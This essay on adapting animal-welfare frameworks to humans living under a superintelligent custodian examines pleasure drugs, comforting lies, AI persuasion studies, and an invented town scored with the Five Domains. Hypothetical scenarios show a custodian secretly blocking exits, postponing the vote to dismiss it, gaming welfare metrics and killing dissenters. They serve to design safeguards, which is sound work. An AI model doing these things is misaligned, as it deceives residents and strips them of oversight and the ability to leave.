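The custodian could make people feel good with a pill instead of a machine. When the philosophers Frank Hindriks and Igor Douven replaced the machine with a pill that gives pleasant experiences without hiding the real world, acceptance rose from 29 to 53 per cent. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats this as a different question, because people on the pill still see their real surroundings and only their feelings stop matching them. Many people would take the pill willingly, and a town on it would look almost normal, so it is a more likely shortcut than the machine.

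In 1972 the psychiatrist Robert Heath, of Tulane University, reported on a young man with electrodes implanted deep in his brain. Given a button that delivered the current, the man pressed it up to 1,500 times in a three-hour session, and he protested when the researchers disconnected him. The neuroscientist Kent Berridge has since questioned whether the man enjoyed it much. The current may mainly have made him want to press again. So a custodian that took eager use as proof of pleasure could misjudge a person's welfare, even if welfare consisted only of pleasure.

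Heath was using the pleasure to try to make a gay man attracted to women, which many psychiatrists at the time considered a treatment. A custodian could be just as confident about its own idea of a healthy mind.

People already use drugs to change how they feel, from wine to antidepressants, and many are better off for the antidepressants. The test should be whether the person asked for the effect and can end it. Someone who is permanently euphoric may agree to anything, including more of the drug. Consent should therefore expire, as it does for the custodian's guidance, and the person should renew it while free of the effect. Patients who cannot safely stop their medicine to renew consent could decide in advance, while well, how long treatment should continue and which human doctor should review it.

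### Comforting lies

When a ewe's lamb dies, a shepherd may skin it and drape the skin over an orphan. The ewe smells her own lamb and lets the orphan suckle. This deception succeeds if we judge it by felt experience, because the orphan gets fed and the ewe stops searching for the lamb she lost. Hardly anyone thinks the shepherd has wronged her.

It would be monstrous for a custodian to deceive people to keep them happy. For example, it could tell a mother that her dead son had moved abroad and send her cheerful video messages in his voice. She might be happier than if she knew the truth, and a superintelligence might be able to keep the secret until she died.

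The philosopher Shelly Kagan described a milder case. A businessman dies happy, believing that his family loves him and his colleagues respect him, but they were all deceiving him for their own gain. Another man has exactly the same experiences, but the love and respect are real. Most people think the second man had the better life.

Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer, who defend hedonism, reply that moral judgements may be distorting this comparison. Readers may prefer the second life because it does more good in the world, not because it was better for the man who lived it. This may be right, but it would not excuse the custodian for lying. A lie can wrong someone without making their life go worse, and a duty can forbid it for that reason alone.

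The mother also needs the truth because she may want to bury her son, change her will or comfort his children. Without it, she would make every later decision about her family on false information, and nobody who knew the truth would be free to tell her.

The custodian can be honest without telling people everything. Most people who may have inherited Huntington's disease, which destroys the brain in middle age, choose not to take the genetic test. If they ask the custodian not to tell them whether they inherited it, it should keep quiet. It may answer "You asked me not to discuss that", but it must not say that they are healthy.

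### Changing what people want

In Aesop's fable, a fox cannot reach some grapes and decides that they were sour. The philosopher Jon Elster used the fable in 1983 to illustrate adaptive preferences, which Nussbaum's list is partly meant to guard against. A custodian that keeps people from leaving could end up satisfying all their desires by waiting for them to stop wanting to leave, or by speeding up that change.

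Amartya Sen gives the example of a health survey that officials conducted among widows and widowers near Calcutta in 1944, the year after the Bengal famine. Of the widowers, 48.5 per cent said they were ill or in indifferent health, compared with 2.5 per cent of the widows, though widows there generally lived in worse conditions. Sen thought the widows had learned to expect very little.

Some adaptation is healthy. A painter who goes blind and comes to love the cello has not been cheated, even though blindness shaped the new desire. It would be different if the custodian had caused the blindness, or could have cured it and chose not to. So a drafter needs to know who removed the person's earlier options and who gains from the change.

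*Against Willing Servitude* (Bales, 2024) considers the reverse case, in which humans engineer an AI's desires. People may one day build AIs that matter morally and want only to serve. Such an AI would enjoy its work and never wish to leave, though it could at any time. Bales argues that creating it would still violate its autonomy, meaning its ability to govern itself. One reason is that all its desires would derive from someone else's, since it would want to vacuum only because a human wanted a clean room. The other is that its makers would have given it those desires to suit themselves.

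Bales supports the second reason with a story by the philosopher Alfred Mele. Ann is a hardworking graduate student. Beth works less and is thriving in her own way, until the dean hypnotises her into having a mind like Ann's. Both now want the same things, but only Ann came to want them in a way that left her in charge of her life. Judging whether someone is autonomous therefore requires examining where their desires came from as well as what they are now.

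Suppose a custodian makes people content to live in custody. The argument from the origin of desires applies here at least as well as it does to AI servants, because the custodian, like the dean, would overwrite what people already wanted, whereas Bales's servants never wanted anything else. The argument from derived desires applies less well, because a contented resident might want to fish, paint and get married, and none of these desires would derive from the custodian's.

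Children whom the custodian designed to be placid are a harder case, because they would have no earlier desires to overwrite. Bales allows that a creator might choose a being's goals without violating its autonomy, provided the creator has the being's flourishing in mind and lets it decide how to pursue that flourishing. A custodian might claim to meet that condition. But a child who cannot want to live without the custodian has lost one of the largest decisions a person could make, and the custodian that designed the child benefits most.

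The custodian might also say that these children have no complaint, because without the design they would not exist. Bales answers with Gregory Kavka's example of a couple who have a child in order to sell it into slavery. They act wrongly even if the child's life is worth living.

Animal breeding is a better precedent for the custodian. People have bred Labradors to enjoy retrieving, and Bales sees no serious violation of autonomy in that, partly because the dogs have plenty of other desires and partly because their agency is simpler than a human's. On Bales's argument, the respect a being is due depends on the kind of agency it has. Humans would have the same kind of agency however intelligent the custodian was, even if it considered their agency simple.

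Bales's original argument may also apply to the custodian. If the custodian matters morally and its makers built it to want nothing but human welfare, they may have wronged it.

### Asking people how they are

Unlike hens, people can tell the custodian how they feel. This ought to be a great advantage, but their answers may be unreliable. People who have been deprived for a long time may honestly say that they are fine, as the Bengal widows show, and a persuasive asker can change the answer.

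*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports on nearly 19,000 conversations that measured how persuasive current AI is. Participants rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a person who argued for it, and rated it again. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who picked the topics, had paid time for research and could win bonuses. The AI still moved people's ratings 4.6 points further. Debaters who then practised against the AI narrowed the gap but did not close it. In another experiment, people could donate part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with an unrelated chat, the AI raised the average gift by 21 pence and professional fundraisers raised it by 7 pence.

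Much of the AI's advantage came from the length and speed of its replies. It replied with 294 words in under a second, while debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers held the AI to human length and speed, it did no better than the practised debaters. Participants could barely tell accurate claims from false ones. Among people who answered again five to ten months later, the effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9.

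A custodian that asked people about their lives at the end of a long, pleasant conversation would be asking when its influence over them was strongest. Short written questions would reduce that influence, at least with today's AI, but a superintelligence might need fewer words to sway people.

The evidence on covert persuasion is more reassuring. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) randomly gave some of 3,160 people a chatbot that quietly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. After eight weeks, opinion had moved by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, whereas a single conversation in which the chatbot argued openly moved it by 21 points. They conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracy, because a chatbot cannot make its users sit through an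 argument. In *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, Tadepalli (2026) similarly argues that the large effects found in studies have not appeared outside them.

Both points are reassuring about chatbots, which people can close, but a custodian could start conversations whenever it liked. People also talk about how their lives are going far more often than they talk about economic policy. Covert influence can work in other settings too. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Ribeiro, 2026) found a large effect when an AI promoted sponsored titles to people choosing an e-book. None of these experiments tested whether an AI can talk people into believing that they are happy. That may be harder than changing their views on taxes, since people live with their own misery every day, or easier, since there are fewer facts to check.

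Ratings are no better a guide, because people often like being flattered or misled. Myra Cheng and colleagues at Stanford had people talk to chatbots about personal quarrels. Those who talked to a flattering chatbot became more certain that they were in the right and less willing to make up, yet they rated its answers more highly. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update that had made ChatGPT overly agreeable, and said that training on users' thumbs-up ratings had probably contributed. *Optimising for Flourishing* (Ruan, Teubner and Bremen, 2026) describes a three-week experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues in which people with more flattering chatbots ended up less satisfied with their face-to-face contacts and more likely to go back to the chatbot.

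*AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result with falsehoods. Nearly 4,000 Americans each discussed a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with an AI that argued either for it or against it. Those who heard the case for the conspiracy found the AI more informative and more collaborative, and trusted AI more afterwards. The thumbs-up ratings for Claude showed much the same pattern. But a later correction undid the damage, and telling the AI to use only accurate information made it far worse at spreading conspiracies. This supports a strict duty of honesty, as long as someone other than the custodian can check the facts.

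People should therefore run their own surveys, with questions they write and interviewers they choose. The custodian should learn what people need from it, such as quieter nights or more doctors, without seeing who said what. Anyone who wants to tell it about a bad day still can.

### People as authors of their own flourishing

Laukkonen and colleagues criticize AI safety much as Mellor criticized the Five Freedoms. They argue that researchers have concentrated on preventing harm, which can leave a system merely "not-unsafe", and they want AI to support flourishing as well. To avoid paternalism, they want flourishing to be "user-authored", so each person decides what the system should help them become. One person might choose an AI that simply follows instructions, and another one that holds them to their long-term plans.

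That works well against drugs and lies that people never asked for, but less well against changed desires, because a custodian that changes what people want also changes what they write. Laukkonen and colleagues partly anticipate this when they warn against systems that steer people in hidden ways. They also want many centres of oversight rather than one. People with only one custodian could not switch to another, so they would need independent human institutions in place of competing systems.

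Ruan and colleagues propose measuring flourishing directly, combining self-reports, records and observed behaviour to cover physical, emotional, financial, relational, spiritual and planetary well-being. They don't let a gain in one area hide a serious loss in another. If everyone took a pill and felt wonderful while their friendships and health collapsed, the emotional score would rise, but the relational and physical scores would fall. Nobody has yet tested the scheme in a field trial, and collecting behavioural data on every resident would take away much of their privacy.

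The table sets the shortcuts against three standards for judging the custodian.

| Shortcut | Felt experience alone | Goals that people author | Flourishing metrics |
|---|---|---|---|
| A mood drug that nobody requested | Allowed | Ruled out | Ruled out if health, work or friendships suffer |
| A comforting lie that nobody discovers | Allowed | Ruled out unless the person asked for it | Probably allowed, since the deceived person's life looks fine |
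| Desires changed to fit custody | Allowed | Possibly allowed, since the changed person approves | Possibly allowed, if life in custody is otherwise good |

The last row needs a rule about history, which Beth's case supplies. Judges would have to ask what people wanted before the custodian intervened and whether they agreed to the change at the time. This is difficult in practice because everyone's desires change and the custodian will have influenced most of them a little. Records that people keep for themselves, such as diaries and old surveys, would help, as would comparison with communities that have little to do with the custodian.

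The metrics have a further weakness if the custodian tries to maximise them. Ruan and colleagues want flourishing to become a governing objective for AI, but they also say that their measure is not a ready-made reward function (a score for an AI to pursue on its own). That caution is essential with a superintelligence, because a custodian that pursued the score would exploit whatever it left out. People can use the measures safely only to find problems, and even then they should change the questions from time to time.

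On feelings, the custodian's text might say:

*The custodian never torments, threatens or humiliates anyone, and it tells people in good time what it is about to do. When people are afraid or unhappy, it helps with the causes and offers comfort that they may refuse. It does not lie to spare anyone's feelings, but keeps quiet about what a person has asked not to know. It may not alter anyone's moods, memories or desires, or put anyone in a simulated life, without consent given beforehand. Consent lapses after a fixed time, and the person renews it while free of the effect. The custodian may not design or raise children to be content with its rule. People find out how they are doing with their own questions and interviewers, and the custodian may not try to influence the answers.*

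The ban on cruelty applies to humans unchanged. Comfort, pleasure and interest also apply, if the custodian offers them and lets people decide what to do with the offer. A promise to prevent all fear and distress is dangerous for people, and so is making the fifth domain, mental state, the custodian's goal, because the surest way to achieve either is to change people so that they feel differently.

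## Scoring a human community with the Five Domains

Mental state should not be the custodian's goal, but people still need a way to judge how well they are living under one. The Five Domains come with a grading procedure that zoos, farm assurance schemes and courts already use. According to the World Organisation for Animal Health's *Explanatory Notes on 'Five Domains' Model*, one Canadian expert has used the model in more than 100 successful prosecutions for cruelty. An assessor who applied the procedure to a town would probably notice if the custodian neglected people, but could easily miss that it confined them.

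### How assessors grade harm and benefit

An assessor has to infer what the animal feels before grading anything. Littlewood and colleagues treat missing supplies only as a warning, much like a hazard in a pen under the Five Domains model. An empty kitchen cupboard is a reason to ask whether a family is hungry, but the family may be eating at a grandmother's house.

Assessors grade each unpleasant feeling from A to E. A means the feeling is absent, B that it is low enough to tolerate, and E that it is extreme. *Operational Details of the Five Domains Model and Its Key Applications* (Mellor, 2017) bases the grade on how severe the underlying condition is, how intense, lasting and reversible the feeling is, and how urgently someone needs to act. A person with a headache for an afternoon might get a B for pain, and a person with years of untreated nerve pain a D or an E. Mellor includes euthanasia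 among the possible responses to bad grades, which anyone grading people would have to remove. If there is little evidence, assessors can use three grades, or just record whether the harm is present.

Straight As would be a bad sign, because people need some hunger and pain as warnings. A healthy, well-fed town should get a B for each. If 10,000 people all got an A for pain, the assessor should check whether someone had drugged them.

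Pleasant experiences have a separate scale of 0, +, ++ and +++. The assessor first grades the opportunity and then how much the animal uses it. Use cannot get a higher grade than opportunity, and the grade for benefit normally equals the grade for use. An excellent swimming pool that nobody visits therefore gets +++ for opportunity but 0 for use and benefit. People also value things they hope never to use, such as a fire escape or the right to divorce, and these would also get 0 for benefit.

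Assessors count each feeling only once. Suppose a damp flat makes a tenant cold, gives him a painful chest infection and leaves him frustrated with his landlord. Cold, pain and frustration are different feelings, so each gets its own grade. The pain could belong under physical environment or health. Mellor and colleagues tell assessors to choose one, arbitrarily if necessary, to avoid giving the pain too much weight or wasting time arguing about where it belongs.

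The assessor also scores friendly contact with a keeper, giving 0 to 3 points each for its frequency, variety, duration and form. The total is the sum of the four scores, from 4 to 12, unless any of them is zero, in which case the total is zero. A total of 8 could mean 2 points for each, or 3 each for frequency and duration and 1 each for variety and form, so a keeper can make up for low scores on variety and form with frequent, long contact.

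Mellor and colleagues describe these numbers as an aid to judgement. In their view, totals can be meaningfully compared for the same situation over time but not between different situations, so a 9 on a farm can't be ranked against a 7 in a zoo. The example below therefore follows one town, as *Changes in the Welfare of an Injured Working Farm Dog* uses the model to follow one dog.

### One town assessed three times

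The town and all its figures are invented. It has 10,000 residents, and the same assessors visit it three times.

On the first visit there is no custodian. The town has a food bank, a hospital with a long waiting list and a coach service to the nearest city.

By the second visit, a custodian supplies food, repairs, medical care and advice to anyone who asks. Residents still run a clinic and several farms of their own, the coach still leaves every morning, and the town can vote to dismiss the custodian.

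By the third visit the custodian runs everything. It has noticed that people who move away fall ill more often, so it has quietly stopped residents from leaving, for their own good. The coach is always under repair, applications for homes elsewhere go missing, and the custodian keeps postponing the vote on whether to dismiss it. So far 300 residents have tried to leave or to force the vote, and failed. Another 1,200 used to want to leave but no longer do. The other 8,500 have never tried and don't know that anything has changed.

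*Translating Ethical Principles into Law, Regulations and Workable Animal Welfare Practices* (2025), which defends the model, specifies that assessors should judge animals individually even when they live in groups. The table therefore gives the grade for the worst-affected residents, with their number where it matters.

| Feeling and domain | No custodian | Services on request | Custodian runs everything |
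|---|---|---|---|
| Hunger (nutrition) | C: 700 people run short of food every month | B: people get hungry before meals, then eat | B: the same |
| Cold (physical environment) | C: 1,200 people live in damp homes | B: some put off asking for repairs | A: the custodian heats every home |
| Pain (health) | D: 400 people wait months for treatment | B: treatment starts within a day | B: the same |
| Loneliness (behavioural interactions) | C: 1,000 people see nobody on most days | B: introductions have helped most of them | A: the custodian talks to anyone who is alone |
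| Frustration (behavioural interactions) | C: 2,000 people cannot afford to leave jobs they hate | B: some projects wait for materials | D: 300 people cannot get out; A for the other 9,700 |

Most of these improvements are real and worth keeping. The last row also shows why the model's designers object to averages. Suppose an assessor converted grades A to E into scores of 0 to 4 and averaged the frustration scores across the town. The average would be 0.4 at the first visit, when 2,000 people scored 2, and 0.09 at the third, when 300 people scored 3. It would have fallen by more than three-quarters since the first visit, when the town had no custodian, although 300 people are now more frustrated than anyone was before. Mellor rejected numerical grades partly to prevent "facile, non-reflective averaging".

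The benefits look less impressive. Each cell in the next table gives the grade for opportunity, then the grade for use, which is also the grade for benefit.

| Source of pleasure | No custodian | Services on request | Custodian runs everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Varied meals | ++, +: many people cannot afford them | +++, ++: most people order something new now and then | +++, +++: the menu changes daily |
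| Time with friends | ++, ++: long working hours limit it | +++, +++: people have more free time and spend it together | +++, +: most people now talk to the custodian instead |
| Learning and making things | +, +: there are few classes and tools | +++, ++: workshops are open to all | +++, ++: workshops are still busy |
| Living elsewhere for a while | ++, +: about 150 people a year can afford it and go | +++, +: anyone can go, and about 150 do | 0, 0: nobody can |

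The assessors notice that people are seeing less of their friends, but the closed exits are harder to detect. The opportunity to live elsewhere has fallen from +++ to 0, while the benefit has dropped only one step, from + to 0, because few residents ever moved away. If nobody had moved, the benefit would have been 0 on all three visits, and the closure would not have changed it.

### Limits that nobody runs into

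The assessors easily find the 300 frustrated residents, who tell them about months spent writing letters and waiting for a coach. *Translating Ethical Principles* proposes a worksheet on which assessors mark each problem as urgent, serious, pressing or of concern and write down a remedy. The deadlines range from immediate action to three months. The assessors might mark "Frustration, D" as serious, which means acting within three days.

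The obvious remedy is to run the coach. But because the worksheet lists a feeling, a custodian could also remove that feeling by offering the 300 people projects at home so absorbing that they forget about leaving. The next assessment would show the same improvement either way.

The 1,200 who have stopped wanting to leave are harder to find. Littlewood, Heslop and Cobb (2023), in *The agency domain and behavioral interactions*, explain that frustration in a confined animal may give way to boredom, depression and helplessness. An assessor would therefore look for residents who had gone quiet, which might work in a bleak institution, where people who have given up tend to look listless. In this town they sing in choirs and grow tomatoes, so they get an A. Some may have changed their minds and others may have adaptive preferences, but both groups would get the same grade.

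The 8,500 residents who never noticed that the exits were closed pose the biggest problem, because secrecy improves the town's grades. A sense of control is one of the pleasant feelings in the model, and Littlewood and colleagues point out that an animal's belief that it has control affects how it feels, whether or not it uses that control. Residents who wrongly think they could catch the coach tomorrow keep that feeling. If the custodian announced the closure, many would become anxious or angry and the grades would fall.

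The closure also damages plans before anyone tries to leave. A 15-year-old who means to study abroad at 20 has already lost that chance, though she won't find out for years. Littlewood, Heslop and Cobb distinguish four levels of agency, the highest of which involves long-term goals. They say the model does not currently cover this level because the evidence so far suggests it is less prominent in other animals. Omitting it is sensible for sheep, but for people it leaves out careers, marriages and most of politics.

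Littlewood, Heslop and Cobb give support both for and against marking the town down for the closed exits alone if nobody minds them. They write that impeding agency is itself a welfare compromise, which suggests an assessor could mark it down. But they also write that a finding in the first four domains affects welfare only if there is a corresponding experience in the fifth, which suggests an assessor could not. A drafter writing for people should allow the lower score, because otherwise a prisoner who never tries the door would count as free.

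The revised Five Provisions would work better here than the Domains. Littlewood and colleagues require "appropriate choices" to involve genuine control, so that different choices lead to different results. An auditor checking that provision would try to leave by buying a coach ticket, and would find that no coach runs. This check would assess care rather than welfare, but it is the best evidence available of whether people can leave.

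Keepers can also have a reason to limit what animals learn. Littlewood, Heslop and Cobb note that zoo animals with more chances to solve problems may become harder to contain, and that a zoo could respond by giving them fewer. They reject that response because animals need agency to develop properly and enjoy using it. A custodian that prevented residents from leaving would be similarly tempted to limit their chances to learn to drive or repair engines.

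### Twelve out of twelve

The contact score rises on each visit. The table shows this score for a typical resident. It also shows how many residents could manage a week without the custodian, a figure that is not part of the model.

| | No custodian | Services on request | Custodian runs everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency | 0 | 2: every few days | 3: all day |
| Variety | 0 | 1: mostly repairs and health | 3: work, jokes, family, dreams |
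| Duration | 0 | 1: a few minutes | 3: hours |
| Form | 0 | 2: polite and clear | 3: warm, in a voice each person likes |
| Total | 0 | 6 | 12 |
| Could manage a week without it | 10,000 | 9,000 | 1,500 |

The custodian earns full marks while most of the town becomes unable to do without it. The assessor would not notice this under any of the four headings, because a dependent resident and a contented one could have the same conversations. The zero on the first visit is also misleading, since residents who had never met a custodian were not missing anything.

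The contact score was never meant to stand alone, and assessors should also grade any harm from dependence on the A to E scale. They would see that harm if the custodian went silent and people panicked, but if the custodian is always there, the panic never happens and the grade stays at A. Assessors could look for hidden dependence by asking volunteers to spend a week without the custodian, with human doctors on call, and observing what they could no longer do. They would also need to grade refusal as a use of agency. Littlewood, Heslop and Cobb count an animal's decision not to interact as a form of control, yet a resident who ignored the custodian would bring the contact score down to zero.

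### The criticisms by Hampton and colleagues

Some animal welfare scientists think nobody should use the model in its present state to produce grades, even for animals. In *Rethinking the utility of the Five Domains model*, Hampton, Hemsworth and colleagues (2023) consider the model a good way to make sure people think of every source of harm and benefit, but unfit as an assessment tool. They include some of their own earlier studies among those that misused it.

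In a typical study, a convener assembles a panel of experts, gives them background reading and asks them for scores. Hampton and colleagues first object that few studies report how the convener chose the experts, who may have a financial interest in the answer or defer to whoever argues most forcefully. They also object that many studies lack clear principles for combining the numerical scores and make little attempt to state how uncertain the scores are. Hardly anyone has checked whether a second panel would reach the same result. Assessors also usually ignore animals that a practice harms by accident, such as owls that eat poisoned rats.

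The model's defenders accept part of this criticism. *Translating Ethical Principles* goes further than the critics on combining scores and rejects any overall welfare score, even one that assessors produce consistently. It dismisses the complaint about accidental harm, arguing that the model is for individuals and that anyone concerned about the owls should assess them separately.

Littlewood and colleagues, who include two of the model's long-standing developers, reply that several of the complaints concern particular uses, such as ranking pest control methods. They concede that inferring feelings and combining evidence are difficult, but say the whole field faces these problems and that assessors can largely address them by carefully reporting their process, evidence and confidence.

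Some researchers have already improved their reporting. *Use of an expert elicitation methodology to compare welfare impacts*, a study of two ways of taking blood from wild badgers, cites Hampton and colleagues and describes how the researchers chose their panel and tried to give its members an equal say. Readers can use these details to spot a biased panel, but not to confirm that an unbiased panel is right about badgers.

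### When the animals can talk and the keeper holds the clipboard

Speech makes feelings much easier to infer. Mellor admits that assessors struggle to tell helplessness, loneliness and boredom apart by watching an animal, but a person can say which of them he feels. Residents can also correct the assessor, sit on the panel and vote on its other members. But they can report only what they have noticed, so speech helps the 300 in the invented town far more than the 8,500.

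It also helps a little with combining scores. A woman can say that she would accept a colder house in return for the coach, whereas a cow cannot express such a trade-off. Her answer applies only to her, so the assessors still cannot weigh her loss against her neighbour's better dinners. The ban on overall scores protects her, because without an overall score the custodian cannot claim that the dinners make up for the loss of the coach.

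The complaint about experts becomes much more serious if the custodian does the assessing. *Introducing the Mellorater* presents a phone app, based on the Five Domains, that pet owners already use to assess animals in their own care. An owner who wants to look after a horse better has little reason to cheat. The custodian in the example also means well. It would sincerely grade the closed exits as a health measure, and no resident would know enough to argue. A panel of outside experts would not help if the custodian had trained them, supplied their data and nominated them.

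If the custodian graded the town a thousand times and got the same result each time, the repetition would not be useful evidence for the grade, because a thousand copies of one system would share its mistakes. Agreement among human observers shows at least that a grade does not depend on who visited. In *Developing a Practical Welfare Assessment Tool for Intensive Sheep and Goat Farming*, a trial in the United Arab Emirates, trained observers agreed about 91 per cent of the time on health and about 84 per cent on nutrition, where some checks involved judging an animal by touch.

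The objection about accidental harm also becomes stronger. Closing the road might ruin a village that sold its vegetables in the town without changing the town's grades. Assessing the village separately is a fair answer when outsiders can see which villages exist and who is affecting them. But a custodian that affects people over a very wide area could affect some whom no assessor had thought to visit, so assessors would have to look for them without relying on the custodian's records.

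A clause on assessment could read:

*Residents choose the assessors and can dismiss them. The custodian takes no part in the grading. Assessors speak to people in private, look for outsiders whom the custodian's actions affect, and test every exit by using it. They publish each grade with the number of people it describes, and never a total. A closed exit counts as a serious harm even if nobody has complained. The custodian must deal with the cause of a bad grade and may not improve it by changing how people feel about the cause.*

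With these changes, assessors can use the A to E scale for people. They can also use the benefit scale if they report opportunities separately and give credit for important ones that nobody has used. The contact score is dangerous for people because a custodian could raise it by making them dependent.

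## What both lists leave out: staying alive, being heard and being able to leave

In the invented town, the only residents with a bad grade for frustration were the 300 who had tried to leave or force a vote. The custodian could raise the town's grade to an A by killing those 300 painlessly in their sleep, as long as nobody missed them. The killings would not breach any of the Five Freedoms, because the victims would feel no hunger, pain or fear. Assessors using the Five Domains would not lower any grades either, because they grade only what living residents feel.

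### Painless killing

The *Report on the welfare implications of farm assurance schemes*, by the Farm Animal Welfare Council (FAWC), applies the Freedoms on the farm, in transit, at market and "at the place of slaughter". FAWC's *Report on the welfare of farmed animals at slaughter or killing* adds that an animal must lose consciousness instantly, or without pain or distress, and must not regain it before it dies. A murderer who used an effective sedative could meet both conditions.

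Many animal welfare scientists see no problem here, because they think an animal has welfare only while it is alive. *Legally accepted pain and other poor welfare in animals* (Broom, 2019) describes welfare as "a characteristic of an animal at a particular time", and so holds that accurate shooting causes no poor welfare if death is instantaneous. The Conversation's *Humane and human don’t mean the same thing* defends putting quality of life before length by asking whether people would rather live to 120 in poverty or to 60 in wealth. It predicts that most would take the shorter life, and they probably would. But they would be choosing for themselves, whereas a chicken killed at about 40 days old has no choice.

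James Yeates, a vet who writes on animal ethics, argued in 2010 that death can be a welfare issue because judgements about welfare can compare having good experiences with not having them. If a hen would have spent tomorrow dustbathing in the sun, dying today deprives her of something good, even though she will feel nothing once dead.

Browning and Veit (2020), in *Is Humane Slaughter Possible?*, measure welfare over a whole life, and count a killing as a harm if it makes that total lower than it would otherwise have been. Jensen (2017), in *How should death be taken into account in welfare assessments?*, likewise wants assessors to compare the different lives an animal could have. A cow killed at five may never have had a bad day, but her life was still worse than if she had lived well to fifteen. Jensen has the stronger argument, because measuring welfare at one moment leaves out the length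 of life, and so cannot show that death is harmless.

The committee that later replaced the farm council, also known as FAWC, acknowledged in *Education, Communication and Knowledge Application in Relation to Farm Animal Welfare* (2011) that its definition of welfare puts no explicit moral value on how long an animal lives. It reported the common view that a healthy animal loses out by dying early, and the opposite view that the animal loses little because it cannot imagine the future as humans can. The philosopher Christopher Belshaw, who holds a version of the second view, thinks death matters morally only to a being that wants to go on living. Belshaw compares an animal's death to a tractor's lack of oil, which is bad for the tractor but creates no moral duty. Browning and Veit reply that experiences matter to an animal, unlike a tractor, even if the animal never looked forward to them.

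A drafter doesn't have to settle that dispute, because people do imagine the future and plan for it. Killing a woman halfway through her medical training would harm her on either view.

Lost welfare would still be a poor basis for a human clause, because a custodian could use it to justify some killings. It might decide that a depressed man has no good years left to lose. Browning and Veit argue that people should consider the life an animal on a bad farm could have in better conditions, but a custodian might think it had already tried everything. It might also kill an unhappy resident and arrange for the birth of a happier one to raise the town's total welfare. Browning and Veit point out that this does nothing for the one who dies. They also suggest that suffering at the end of life is especially bad because nothing later can make up for it. A custodian could take that as a reason to kill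 everyone at 70, before they decline. The clause should therefore forbid killing outright instead of asking the custodian to weigh what each person would lose.

A duty to keep people alive would go too far. *The eight freedoms of farm animal wellbeing*, a 2025 proposal in The Ecological Citizen to extend the farm list, would protect animals from premature death "to the greatest extent possible" and add a freedom to grow old. It also adds a name for every animal and affection between animals and their carers. These additions would make a cow's life much better. But a custodian that had to prevent premature death in people would have to force-feed hunger strikers and treat patients who had refused, so the human clause should only require it to offer treatment.

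Such an offer could greatly increase a town's population. If the 10,000 residents live to 80 on average and their number is stable, about 125 are born and 125 die each year. If the custodian cured ageing and births continued at that rate, the population would roughly double in 80 years. The residents might then have to choose between longer lives and more children, and the custodian should leave that choice to them.

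A custodian could also end humanity without killing anyone, by preventing all further births. According to The Ecological Citizen, some animal liberationists want domestic animals to die out humanely because they consider domestication a form of domination. A custodian might reason the same way about humans. Neither list would count this as a harm, because both deal only with animals that already exist.

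The ban on killing has two difficult cases. The first is a gunman who is about to shoot someone. A superintelligence would rarely need to kill him to stop him, and an exception would let it decide who counts as a threat. The second is a dying patient who asks for help to end her life. Some countries allow this, but the custodian should take no part, because it could probably persuade a tired patient to ask.

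*The custodian never kills anyone. It offers everyone the treatment they need to stay alive, which adults may refuse, and if there is not enough for all, people decide who comes first. Where human law allows help to die, only human doctors may give it. The custodian may not prevent people from having children or press them to have fewer.*

### Roosevelt's other two freedoms

Roosevelt's influence on the farm list is well documented only for its name. Webster writes that Brambell's committee took the phrase from the Four Freedoms, but he joined the government's advisory body 14 years after the committee reported. Mellor adds that Webster kept the term partly because "freedom" was evocative. Neither account shows that anyone derived the items on the farm list from Roosevelt's. The table compares the two lists, using Roosevelt's explanations from his *1941 State of the Union Address*.

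| Roosevelt's freedom | What Roosevelt meant by it | Nearest item on the farm list |
|---|---|---|
| Of speech | Speech and expression, everywhere in the world | None |
| Of worship | Every person may worship God in their own way | None |
| From want | Economic agreements that secure a healthy peacetime life for every nation | Freedom from hunger and thirst, and from discomfort |
| From fear | Worldwide disarmament, until no nation could attack a neighbour | Freedom from fear and distress, through treatment that avoids mental suffering |

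The last row matters most for a custodian. Roosevelt wanted to remove the power to attack, whereas the farm council asked keepers to prevent fear. A custodian could meet the council's standard by being gentle, but it could not meet Roosevelt's while it kept the power to overpower anyone who opposed it.

The FDR Library traces the influence of the Four Freedoms to the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, whose preamble names all four. People under a custodian would need the two that the farm animal list lacks, freedom of speech and freedom of worship. Freedom of worship would protect believers from a custodian that considered their religion false and wanted to correct them. The custodian should answer their questions honestly but not interfere with their prayers.

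Freedom of speech would be worth little if the custodian carried every message and decided who saw it. Even if everyone could hear them, people might find that nobody acted on what they said. In the comments on *AI welfare vs. AI rights*, an Effective Altruism Forum post, its author argues that humans exploit animals largely because animals cannot negotiate. A commenter rightly replies that being able to talk with American slaveholders did not protect the people they enslaved.

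The animal frameworks come closest to giving animals a voice in the 2026 provisions, where Littlewood and colleagues ask for human contact that an animal can "influence or avoid". A dog should be able to signal that it dislikes a handler's touch, or walk away. This gives the dog some say over the encounter but none over who owns it. A human clause has to cover the custodian's general conduct too:

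*People may speak, publish and worship as they choose within human law, using channels that the custodian does not run. When people object to what it does, the custodian replies in public, gives its real reasons and says what it will change.*

### Sparrow's argument against kind masters

A custodian could answer every objection politely and still do as it liked. The philosopher Robert Sparrow, who argues that people should not want to be a kind AI's pets, thinks this power would make them unfree even if they agreed with everything it did.

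Sparrow relies on Philip Pettit, a political philosopher in the *republican* tradition, which is unrelated to the American party. Pettit says that one agent dominates another to the extent that it can interfere arbitrarily in choices the other is in a position to make. Interference is arbitrary if nothing forces the agent to follow the interests of the people affected, as those people judge them. The traditional example is a slave with a gentle master. The master may never give an unwelcome order, but the slave does as he pleases only because the master lets him.

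The argument then runs as follows:

1. People are free only if nobody has arbitrary power over their choices, including power that nobody uses.
2. Power over people stops being arbitrary only if they can effectively contest its decisions.
3. People can contest a government's decisions effectively because, in the last resort, they can overthrow it.
4. A superintelligence could defeat any human attempt to limit its power.
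5. So people could not effectively contest its decisions, and it would dominate them however kind it was.

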